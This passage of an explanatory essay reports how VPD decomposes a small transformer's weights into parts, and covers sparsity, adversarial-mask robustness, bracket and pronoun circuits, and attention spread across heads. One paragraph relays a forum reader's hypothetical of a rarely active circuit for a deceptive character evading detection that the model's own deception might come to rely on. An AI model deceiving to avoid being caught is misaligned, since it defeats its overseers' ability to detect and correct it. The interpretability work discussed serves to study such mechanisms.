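2. Predict the importance of every subcomponent at each of the 32,768 token positions.
3. Take two steps of gradient ascent on the adversarial values of r.
4. Run the model with adversarial masks and again with random masks. In both cases, mask only a random selection of the matrices.
5. Change the subcomponents and the predictor slightly to reduce the total loss, and change the adversarial values once more to increase the error.

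The total is

```
total = 0.5 × error under adversarial masks
      + 0.5 × error under random masks
      + 0.0002 × importance loss
      + 0.0001 × frequency loss
      + 10,000,000 × mean squared remainder
```

The error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The large weight on the remainder compensates for the tiny squared entries. During training, VPD lowers the exponent p from 2 to 0.4, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of the needed parts.

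### How few parts each token needs

The language model is a transformer with a residual stream of 768 numbers at each token position. Each of its four layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that works on each position separately. An attention block has four weight matrices and an MLP has two, for 24 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They decomposed the 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. They left out the matrix that converts tokens into activations and back, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

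They offered VPD 38,912 subcomponents. It used 9,972 of them, counting a subcomponent as in use if its average importance was above one in a million:

| Layer | Offered | In use | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The average token position needs 205 subcomponents, which is 2.1% of those in use, or between eight and nine per matrix. Comparing the 205 with the ranks of the matrices is more informative, because the ranks do not depend on how many subcomponents VPD uses. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of up to 768, so singular value decomposition would return up to 18,432 parts, and nearly all of them would contribute something at every position.

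The 9,972 subcomponents in use probably do not make up all of the weights. The six matrices in the second layer have a combined rank of up to 4,608, and trained matrices usually come close to full rank, but VPD uses only 848 subcomponents there. The rest of those weights must lie in subcomponents that are almost never needed, or in the remainder. Some of it may be left over from the weights' random initial values. VPD therefore divides the weights into working parts and a large idle part, and both can be nonzero at every connection.

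A sum that needs only 205 of 9,972 parts is good evidence against the strong version of superposed storage, if the model really works without the other parts.

The behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues studied in detail are general patterns, such as closing brackets, rather than knowledge of individual facts, so the result does not show that the model stores its facts separately. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* introduces the method with a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France, and argues that one should be able to remove this knowledge on texts that do not call for it. That would be close to the discrete storage whose existence Ramsey and colleagues denied.

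### What is lost without the other parts

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They left out the remainder and masked the subcomponents in several ways:

| Parts kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
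| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss rises from 2.72 to 2.84 when random masks remove on average half of the subcomponents that VPD calls unneeded, and to 2.94 when all of them are removed. The typical value of q (its geometric mean) falls from 6.7% for the original model to 5.3% without any of them. The model still writes recognisable text, but these subcomponents jointly contribute to its predictions. More thorough searches for damaging combinations still find masks that wreck the output.

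Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their importances sort subcomponents into needed and unneeded, even though subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. The figure of 205 therefore depends partly on how much accuracy they chose to give up for a shorter description. A stricter accuracy standard would raise it, but nobody has measured by how much.

The last column of the table converts each loss into a share of the model's training. A value of 11.8% means the ablated model predicts only as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues could find only one earlier figure for comparison, 10%, from an experiment that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse reconstruction. They consider their range of 8% to 27% favourable because they replaced all 24 matrices at once.

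The comparison is weak. The 27% comes from random masks, which leave half of the unneeded parts in place on average, whereas the sparse reconstruction of GPT-4 used only its active directions. The like-for-like range is 8% to 12%. The measure also depends on how long each model had trained. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. For the small model, a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost 18% of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

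### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained two kinds of transcoder to imitate the same model's MLPs. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of several. The team replaced all four MLPs with transcoders at once and measured how much the loss increased.

VPD did better than transcoders at any given level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained new transcoders on the final output, and VPD's advantage disappeared.

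The new transcoders had a different weakness. One can train them on clean inputs, the activations that the original model would have at each layer, or on inputs that already contain the errors of the transcoders before them. The increases in loss for per-layer transcoders depended heavily on whether training and testing matched:

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
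|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that performs well only when the transcoders before it make their usual errors has learned to compensate for those errors, not to do what the MLP does. VPD has less room to compensate because it runs the model's own architecture with some of its weights removed. VPD's stability is better evidence of faithfulness than its original advantage, which came from comparing methods with different goals. Oddly, VPD's increase is larger here than the 0.23 in the previous table, where the masks also applied to the attention matrices. Masking fewer matrices should normally do less damage.

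### Do the parts make sense?

Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to compare how interpretable the parts are. A language model is given several texts in which a subcomponent is important and one in which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output.

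This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1; VPD scored much worse when they were included. The cut-off is defensible because it barely affects the model's predictions, raising the loss from 2.94 to 2.95. But the worse score without it means that many subcomponents also have faint uses that do not fit their main pattern.

The test also shows only which texts a subcomponent matters on, not what it does there. A subcomponent could be important on a tidy category of texts and still contribute to several computations. Bushnaq and colleagues had a commercial language model write a short label for each of 10,000 subcomponents. They noticed that the labels missed the role of two subcomponents that respond to tokens right after the start of a text.

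### More capacity, the same number of parts

If the number of parts grew whenever VPD had more subcomponents available, it would reflect the size of the decomposition and not the structure of the weights. To test for this feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run.

VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents as the number available rose from about 19,000 to 156,000, with little change in sparsity or reconstruction. These counts are lower than 9,972 because this test counted only subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. VPD's stable count is the strongest of the indirect results, because VPD could have used many more subcomponents but did not. The count is not a fixed property of the model,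 however, and would probably change with the importance penalty, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as one of the most sensitive settings.

They also looked for splitting directly by comparing the directions that parts write. If a part in a small decomposition closely resembles several parts in a larger one, the larger one has probably split it. They counted a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Among the units of the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the larger version. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest decompositions.

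This second test is less convincing than it looks. VPD's subcomponents differ so much between runs that many have no match in another run, so they could not have two.

### Different runs, different parts

The low resemblance also appears between runs of the same size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starting points. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosines:

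| Method and what was compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |

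The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their written directions times the cosine between their read directions, so it is low unless both match. The average of 0.28 is far above the 0.01 for subcomponents before training, but it is still low, because at that cosine the best rescaled copy of one matrix accounts for only about 8% of the other's squared size. The average could come from a mixture of near-perfect matches and complete failures.

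The disagreement between runs could be harmless. As with the undivided identity matrix, two runs could disagree about every subcomponent inside a block and still agree on the block. If this happened throughout the language model, grouping subcomponents into components should make the runs much more similar, but it raised their average similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The explanation could still be right, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned their grouping method carefully, and the method joins only subcomponents that are important at the same token position.

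They also suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. One division into separable parts would still be enough to refute the strong reading of superposed storage, which is that there are no such parts. But it would then be a mistake to treat any particular subcomponent as *the* place where the model keeps some ability. SPD recovered the same columns of the five-feature network from different starting points, and nothing comparable is true of the language model.

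### Larger models

*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced the work, described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One obstacle is the amount of computing required. VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the language model, but its predictor is so large that, by a rough estimate, the predictor alone required twice as much computing as the original training. No one appears to have published a full VPD decomposition of a larger language model.

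Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single matrices from larger models. On one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, VPD's subcomponents scored 0.20 on an intruder test, the same as guessing. Pairs of subcomponents were also active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers' own method scored 0.62 with an overlap of 0.03. It also did better than VPD on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

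VPD's poor score may be due to the settings as much as the method. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the learning rates and the importance penalty usually need extensive tuning for each new model, and developers of a rival method have less reason to do that tuning. Still, VPD failed this outside test on larger models.

The new method's success is not evidence of separable weights either. The method learns a sparse description of the activations and uses it to decide which rank-one matrices are active at each token. Cao and colleagues train these matrices to reproduce the original matrix's output. They dropped the VPD losses that train the parts to add up to the original weights and to keep working when different combinations are removed, because these losses had mixed or negative effects on their results. They describe the transcoder as a special case of their approach. The rank-one matrices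 can therefore imitate the original matrix accurately without being parts of it.

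## Predicting a closing bracket with unneeded parts removed

The average token position needs 205 subcomponents, but the average does not show how they produce a prediction, so Bushnaq and colleagues traced two individual predictions through the language model. In the main example, the text so far is `< u , v`, and the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. To predict this bracket, the model has to carry information about the opening bracket forward to the position of the `v`. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 14 parts are enough for this prediction under one test and that 158 are needed under a stricter one.

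### Finding the parts behind one prediction

At 205 per position, the four tokens would typically need about 800 subcomponents, many of which matter only for other predictions. To find the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues left the subcomponents as they were and trained new importances for this text alone:

```
loss = -ln( probability of ">" after v ) + β × importance loss
```

Training starts from the importances that VPD predicted and pushes as many as possible to zero while keeping the closing bracket likely. The subcomponents whose importance stays above zero form the circuit for this prediction.

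The size of the circuit depends on the masks used in training. In the naive version, each part's mask equals its importance, so the model runs with all the unneeded parts removed at once, and the resulting circuit has 14 parts. In the adversarial version, half of the prediction loss comes from random masks and half from masks adjusted by four steps of gradient ascent to make the predictions worse. This gives the circuit of 158 parts.

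Because this test uses only one text, the attack cannot be required to use the same masks on other texts. To prevent it from exploiting accidental effects, Bushnaq and colleagues instead restrict it to setting masks for subcomponents that VPD had already rated as needed on this text, and give all the others random masks.

### How the open bracket reaches the v

The route runs mainly through attention. The query matrix at the current position and the key matrix at each earlier position determine how much the current position takes from each earlier one. The value matrix determines what it takes, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. In the larger circuit, the information travels as follows:

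1. The first layer's MLP processes each token separately.
2. The second layer's attention copies information from the opening bracket to the v. The query part at the v is a general-purpose one that helps positions attend to recent tokens. At the bracket, one key part serves the same general purpose and another responds to punctuation and formatting. Eight value parts select what to copy, three of them mainly for opening angle brackets, and five output parts write it at the v.
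3. The third layer's attention returns to the bracket more selectively. What the second layer wrote at the v helps to activate a query part for closing delimiters, which matches key parts that respond to opening ones. Nine value parts and fourteen output parts carry the result.
4. The MLPs of the third and fourth layers turn this information into a prediction. Each contains one of the two parts with the largest direct effect on the closing angle bracket.

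Bushnaq and colleagues estimated these influences from derivatives, much as APD did, so the route is approximate. They checked it by removing parts from the real model and leaving everything else in place:

| Removed from the real model | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Second-layer attention outputs at the v | 0.015 |
| Third-layer attention outputs at the v | 0.02 |
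| Fourth-layer attention outputs at the v, except one | 0.498 |
| Main part in the third layer's MLP | 0.243 |
| Main part in the fourth layer's MLP | 0.158 |
| Both main MLP parts | 0.046 |

Only one part of the fourth layer's attention ruins the prediction when removed. Bushnaq and colleagues think this part sets the usual size of the activations and does no sophisticated computation.

Some of the damage is specific. Removing the third layer's attention outputs raises the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicts a closing bracket but has lost the information about which kind. This fits the texts on which those parts are normally active, many of which contain angle brackets or markup. The match makes the deficit better evidence of what those parts do, as it did for the hidden units that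 Medler, Dawson and Kingstone removed.

None of the circuit's query parts seemed to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might predict a closing bracket straight after the u. It does, with a probability of 0.119, higher than for any other token. But it does not predict one straight after the comma, so other parts must take account of the unfinished list.

### Fourteen parts or 158

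The 14-part circuit contains the core of the same route. It includes both main MLP parts, two of the third layer's attention outputs and a value part that reads the opening bracket. The path Bushnaq and colleagues trace through the circuit does not use the second layer's attention. These 14 parts predict the closing bracket correctly when everything else is removed, but they fail completely under adversarial masks.

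This alone does not make it clear that the larger circuit is the better account, since an attack might be unfair to the smaller one. A more informative experiment removes the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-part circuit. Under adversarial masks, the probability of the closing bracket is then 0.021, close to the real model's 0.015 without those outputs. Under naive masks, which remove everything outside the circuit, the probability stays at about 1.000. Someone using only naive masks would conclude that the second layer's attention did not matter, although the real model cannot make the prediction without it.

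The naive test goes wrong because it also removes the parts that support competing tokens. Suppose only two tokens compete. Some parts add 3 to the score of the angle bracket, and others add 2.8 to the score of the round bracket. The model gives the angle bracket a probability of 0.55. If we remove half of the angle bracket's support, its probability falls to 0.21 because the round bracket now has the higher score. But if we have already removed the parts that favour the round bracket, the same loss of support only reduces the probability from 0.95 to 0.82. In the real model, many parts may be needed only to outweigh or suppress alternatives.

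A circuit that predicts the bracket with near certainty therefore imitates the model poorly, since the model gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. The loss favors such circuits because it falls as the probability of the right token rises, even above the model's own probability. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative that would have avoided this problem by matching all the model's output probabilities at the chosen position.

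Their pronoun study had a similar result. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning left 150 parts and naive pruning left six:

| Masks | 150-part circuit | Six-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the circuit removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Pruning with random masks alone does not solve the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues got a 14-part circuit this way, and it also fell below 0.0005 under attack. Even the 150-part circuit drops below the model's own 0.586, so it leaves out some of the relevant computation.

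The six parts left by naive pruning are still informative, although pruning misses many others that matter. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Removing the last part of the gender path from the real model changes its top prediction to "his". The six parts also predict "her" if "lady" replaces "princess", so they are not just a stored answer to one sentence.

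These sizes are not strictly comparable. The penalty on importance was 1.0 for the six-part circuit and 0.09 for the 150-part one, which favored a smaller circuit much more strongly in the first case. The penalties in the bracket study were closer, 0.1 and 0.05, so its comparison of 14 parts with 158 is fairer. Still, neither circuit has a single size. The most convincing evidence against naive pruning remains the test that removed the second layer's attention outputs from the real model, because it involves neither an attack nor a penalty.

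Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers look for circuits by masking without an adversary, as many do. Some independent evidence comes from transformers that Gao and colleagues trained with most of their weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they pruned these models to small circuits for simple tasks on Python code. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the model computes its answers.

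### One made-up part per input

Testing many combinations of removals also matters more generally, because otherwise a decomposition could get a perfect score by having a separate made-up component for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a decomposition. For each input x, it has a simple component that gives the original output on x and is labeled important only on x. One last component makes the total equal the network's weights and is labeled unimportant on every input.

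The four-weight layer with the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can be divided in this way:

```
2  1      2  0      0  1      1.5  1.5      -1.5 -1.5
1  2   =  1  0   +  0  2   +  1.5  1.5   +  -1.5 -1.5
```

The leftmost part gives the right output for (1, 0), the next for (0, 1) and the next for (1, 1). The last part is there only to make the four add up exactly to the weights. All four have rank one, and each input needs only one of them. The true decomposition, which splits the weights into columns, needs two parts for (1, 1), so the invented one looks better if we only test removing all the unneeded parts together.

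Yet it explains nothing about the layer. Each of the three useful parts comes from a single input and its output, so one could construct them without looking at the weights. For a language model, the result would be a giant table of texts and predictions, with no information about how the model computes those predictions or what it would predict for a new text.

We can detect the fake decomposition by removing the unneeded parts in other combinations. On the input (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 1). If we also keep the part for (1, 1), the output becomes (3.5, 2.5). If we keep the correction instead, it becomes (0.5, −0.5). The columns don't have this problem, because the right-hand column contributes nothing on (1, 0), however much of it we keep.

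### Joining explanations

The strict test also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose that one set of parts explains the model's output on x1 and another explains its output on x2. If the decomposition is mechanistically faithful, the two sets together should work on both inputs:

```
f(x1, parts for x1)  ≈  f(x1, parts for x1 and x2)
f(x2, parts for x2)  ≈  f(x2, parts for x1 and x2)
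```

This follows from the definition, which requires the output on x1 to be preserved whichever combination of unneeded parts is switched on. Adding the parts for x2 only switches some of those unneeded parts back on.

In the four-weight layer, the left column explains the input (1, 0) and both columns together explain (1, 1). Joining these explanations gives the whole matrix, which is correct on both inputs. The invented parts for these inputs also work separately, but joining them gives (3.5, 2.5) instead of (2, 1) on the first input and (5, 4) instead of (3, 3) on the second, so they can't both describe the same layer.

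Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually to explain the whole model. They say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. Whether the explanations can be combined also matters for the connectionist claim, because a mechanism has to be the same part of the weights from one input to the next. A collection of parts that each work only in isolation would not show that the weights contain mechanisms.

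### A longer attack

They measured its robustness by attacking 128 texts of 512 tokens each with one shared set of masks. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model typically gives likely tokens about 44% of their original probability. At 3.84, this share is about 2%. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than random guessing, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

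Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps of their search. The true worst case could be worse, because a search can't rule out a more harmful combination than the one it finds. They call their search method relatively primitive, so a better one might do the same damage in fewer steps.

The decomposition therefore fails the requirement of mechanistic faithfulness, if we take that requirement literally. A defender of superposed storage could argue that the supposedly unneeded parts each affect the output substantially, but that their effects cancel out when all the parts are present.

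One less damaging explanation is that the test is too strict because it treats every subcomponent separately. If two subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, they only need to be removable together. The attack can keep one and remove the other, which might cause damage even when keeping both or removing both would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much this matters in practice. They suggest grouping subcomponents during training so that the masks can treat each group as a unit.

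Another possible explanation is harmless interference. The model may contain idle circuits that each cause a slight disturbance. These disturbances normally cancel out, but an attack can keep only the ones that push in the same direction. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates an interference weight in a trained transformer, so this kind of interference isn't confined to toy models.

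This explanation is less convincing here because the masks are shared. Unrelated disturbances should not add up on most of 128 texts at once, yet the average divergence after 160 steps is very large. So at least some of the damage probably comes from systematic faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

### How much robustness to demand

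Researchers who demand too little robustness may accept invented parts like those in the lookup table, but if they demand too much, they may reject a good decomposition because an attack can exploit harmless interference.

The second danger grows with the number of parts. Suppose that n idle parts have effects of equal size on an output, half of them positive and half negative. The worst combination keeps only the parts with one sign and causes an error n/2 times the size of a single effect, while random masks typically cause an error of √(n/12) times that size. The worst case is therefore √(3n) times the typical one, which would be about 170 times for the nearly 9,800 subcomponents that the language model uses but does not need at an average position. Under these assumptions, a fixed limit on the worst-case error becomes harder to meet as a network gets larger, even if its mechanisms are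 no more entangled.

Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer, but they propose a practical one. A decomposition is robust enough if it survives the removals someone would realistically make to understand or edit the model, on the inputs that person cares about. For example, to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology, we would remove parts that are important in texts about biology and unimportant elsewhere. We would not choose them for their accidental effects on a text about cooking, so those effects would be very unlikely to add up. If they did, the edited model would probably go wrong on only a few texts.

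They apply the same reasoning to the idle circuits. These circuits contribute slightly to the output, but their contribution matters only under extremely rare combinations of masks and inputs. Leaving them out keeps the description "mostly" faithful and makes it far shorter.

This answer is reasonable for many edits, and the random masks give it some support, since they damaged the language model's predictions far less than a long attack does. But unlike a random mask, a planned edit removes related parts together. Bushnaq and colleagues tried a hand edit, but it rewrites only one part, so it is a weak test of removing many.

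The bracket study shows that the practical answer can also be too lenient. The most natural way to test a circuit is to remove everything outside it, and both the 14-part circuit and the lookup table pass that test. If researchers realistically wanted to make only that kind of removal, both would be acceptable under the practical answer. The list of realistic removals therefore has to include at least partial removals and removals that leave other mechanisms running, and researchers should settle the list before they see the results.

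The answer is also less reassuring if someone is trying to break the edited model. An attacker usually cannot choose which parts the developers remove, but can try many inputs until one triggers a failure. Failures that are very rare in ordinary text might then be easy to find.

The connectionist claim also needs a standard that does not depend on what anyone plans to edit, because such plans should not affect whether a network's weights contain separable mechanisms. A better standard might use combinations of parts that the model needs on other inputs. The lookup table would fail this test, since joining its parts for two inputs ruins both outputs. Harmless interference would usually pass, because the parts needed on one text are not chosen for their accidental effects on another. For future work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar approach that focuses the attack on combinations of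 parts that other texts in the same batch need. Until someone tries it, it will be hard to say how much of the divergence of 25.3 reflects combinations that matter.

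## Attention behaviours spread over several heads, and an edit by hand

In the bracket example, the second layer's attention used a general-purpose query part and two key parts to fetch information about the opening bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues also studied these parts on ordinary text and found that they span several attention heads. Designers divide a transformer's attention blocks into heads, and researchers usually study attention one head at a time. Parts that span heads raise the question of whether a mechanism can be spread over a network's built-in units and still be a separable part of its weights.

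### Heads, queries and keys

Each attention block in the language model has six heads that work in parallel. At every token position, a head multiplies the activations by its share of the query matrix to get a list of 128 numbers called the query, and by its share of the key matrix to get another list of 128 numbers called the key. The dot product of the query at the current position and the key at an earlier position is the attention score for those two positions. The softmax function converts a head's scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much the head copies from each position. Because the softmax is exponential, adding 3 to one score multiplies that position's weight by about 20 relative to the others, while adding 3 to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

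In each layer, the model stores the query weights of all six heads in one matrix and their key weights in another, and VPD decomposes these whole matrices. Each subcomponent has one read direction v, shared by all the heads, and a write direction u with 768 entries, 128 for each head. VPD's losses contain no term for the boundaries between heads.

### A score as a sum over pairs

Both the query and the key are sums over subcomponents, so their dot product can be multiplied out. With x for the activations at the current position and y for those at the earlier one, this gives

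```
query = sum over query parts c of  (v_c · x) u_c
key   = sum over key parts d of    (v_d · y) u_d

score = query · key
      = sum over all pairs (c, d) of
        (v_c · x) × (u_c · u_d) × (v_d · y)
```

The first factor is how strongly the query part responds to the current token, and the last is how strongly the key part responds to the earlier one. The middle factor is the overlap between the directions the two parts write. Each head has its own 128 entries of u_c and u_d, so the same pair can have a different overlap in each head. If the two responses are 2 and 3, the pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score in a head where the overlap is 0.5, and subtracts 0.6 in a head where the overlap is −0.1.

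VPD used 15 query parts and 48 key parts in the second layer, so each score there is a sum of 720 such terms, plus small contributions from the remainders and from subcomponents that VPD hardly used.

The formula still lacks one ingredient, the distance between the two tokens. The model encodes distance by rotating its queries and keys, a scheme called rotary position embedding, so the middle factor is really the overlap after a rotation that depends on the distance. Imagine a head with only two dimensions, a rotation of 30 degrees per token, and two write directions that line up at a distance of one token:

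| Tokens back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

This pair favours the previous token even if both parts respond equally to every token in the text. In the toy head, the overlap would return to 1 at a distance of 13 tokens. Real heads rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, which makes such repeats much weaker.

Bushnaq and colleagues calculated this overlap for every pair of parts, in every head and at every distance, after scaling for the lengths of the read directions. The calculation uses only the weights, except for the sign, which comes from how the parts typically respond to real text.

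### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that gives most of its attention to the previous token. In this model's second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), head 1 gives that token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer also give it substantial weight, so studying head 1 alone would miss some of the behaviour.

The largest query part in the layer, number 316, and the largest key part, number 329, looked like good candidates for producing attention to recent tokens. Both have their greatest weight in head 1 and substantial weight in other heads. In head 1 and other heads, their overlap is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. If the pair is responsible, removing it should reduce attention to recent tokens in all of these heads.

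Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first removed query parts one at a time and averaged the attention over a set of texts. Removing part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong, while removing other query parts made no visible difference. Then, on individual texts, they subtracted only the term for query part 316 and key part 329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens again fell sharply in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. The second test is more specific, because removing part 316 also removes the terms for its pairs with other key parts.

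The overlaps give an account of the pair's job that does not depend on the ablation, so the deficit is better evidence than it would be alone. But an average over many texts hides the effect of any part that matters on only a few tokens, so the lack of a visible effect does not show that the other query parts do nothing. Part 316 is also the largest piece of its matrix, so removing it would probably do the most damage in any case. Singular value decomposition might well find a similar piece, and a comparison would show how much VPD adds here.

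Bushnaq and colleagues also asked whether the heads all copy the same information from the previous token. Each head can copy at most 128 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The dimensions that different heads read overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and the dimensions they write overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. These effects are weak, but they suggest that the heads share a rule for which token to attend to and mostly copy different information from it. Spreading the behaviour over several heads would then let the model copy more information than one head could.

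### Parts that are almost always needed

VPD rates query part 316 as needed on 96.7% of tokens and key part 329 on 99.8%. This fits poorly with the assumption that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. The usual evidence that a mechanism is separable is that removing it does no harm where it isn't needed, but this can be tested on only about one token in 30 for the query part and one in 500 for the key part. The evidence that the pair is a separable mechanism therefore has to come from what kind of attention disappears when the pair is removed.

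A reader of the forum post by Bushnaq and colleagues raised a broader version of this worry. To the reader, the approach seemed to rely on each part affecting only a small subset of tokens, but the reader guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many. For example, a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might be fairly rarely active on pretraining text but active much more often after further training, if the model's own deception depended on it.

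In reply, one of the developers behind the forum post cited the previous-token pair as a mechanism that VPD captures with two rank-one parts even though the model uses it on nearly every token. This answers the reader's objection for a single constant mechanism. Most of the layer's other parts are needed on only a fraction of tokens, which helps distinguish them from the constant pair. The objection still applies to a layer with several constant mechanisms, which VPD could mix together as freely as the two halves of the identity matrix.

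### Punctuation, and "it is"

Query part 316 has a second partner, key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, as well as to some common words such as "the" and "and". VPD rates this key part as needed on 16% of tokens. The pair's overlap is strongest at longer distances, so it draws attention to boundaries further back in the text. The range differs between heads:

| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
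|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | a few tokens back |
| 1 | from boundary tokens to themselves |
| 2 | weak, and only very recent ones |
| 3 | unclear; apparently a smaller set of boundary tokens, mostly nearby |
| 4 | many tokens back |

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations. The bracket study supports the first suggestion, since key part 119 was one of the two at the opening bracket. They based the other two suggestions on the overlaps and inspecting the attention in sample texts, which is weaker evidence than an ablation.

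The third behaviour is more selective. Query part 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually needed only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". After "she" or "they", it responds just as strongly but is mostly unneeded. This is because, in the formula, a query part adds to a score only if a key part with an overlapping write direction responds to an earlier token. The key parts that overlap with part 308 are 218, which responds to "it", and 485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

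The model can thus distinguish "there is a problem" from "she is a doctor", which tend to continue differently. The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key parts overlap only partly in what they detect. In "make it probable", the pair with key part 218 picks out the "it" but the pair with key part 485 does not. The same four value parts are the most likely to be needed alongside either key part, so the two pairs also copy similar information.

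### Spread out but separable

Most query and key parts in the layer have some weight in every head. This is only weak evidence that the behaviours are spread out, because a part covers all six heads by default. To confine one to a single head, training would have to shrink five sixths of its write direction to zero. But query part 308 has most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere, which shows that VPD can find a fairly local part when there is one. The wide spread of part 316 is therefore probably a property of the model rather than a result of VPD's default. The ablation supports this, since it had effects in several heads.

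Heads and mechanisms do not correspond one to one in this layer. Deleting head 1 would remove only some of the layer's attention to previous tokens, and it would also remove that head's attention to boundaries. Deleting the term for parts 316 and 329 removes attention to recent tokens from all the heads and leaves the other terms in the scores unchanged. A mechanism can therefore be spread over several heads and still be separable in parameter space, just as the memory of the rose was spread over all sixteen connections and still formed a single matrix.

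The weak reading of superposed storage fits the layer well, because each head's query weights serve several behaviours. But attention to the previous token has its own term in the scores, even though no head is dedicated to it, and this is relevant to the strong reading.

Part 316 serves two behaviours, so it is not a separable mechanism for either. It resembles the shared part S in the sum that would have refuted Ramsey and colleagues, and the key parts resemble the specific ones. Removing key part 119 should then stop attention to distant boundaries but leave attention to the previous token intact, and removing key part 329 should do the reverse. Bushnaq and colleagues describe removing query parts and output parts from this layer, but not key parts, so this prediction is untested. All three behaviours are also general ways of fetching information, unlike the individual beliefs that Ramsey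 and colleagues had in mind.

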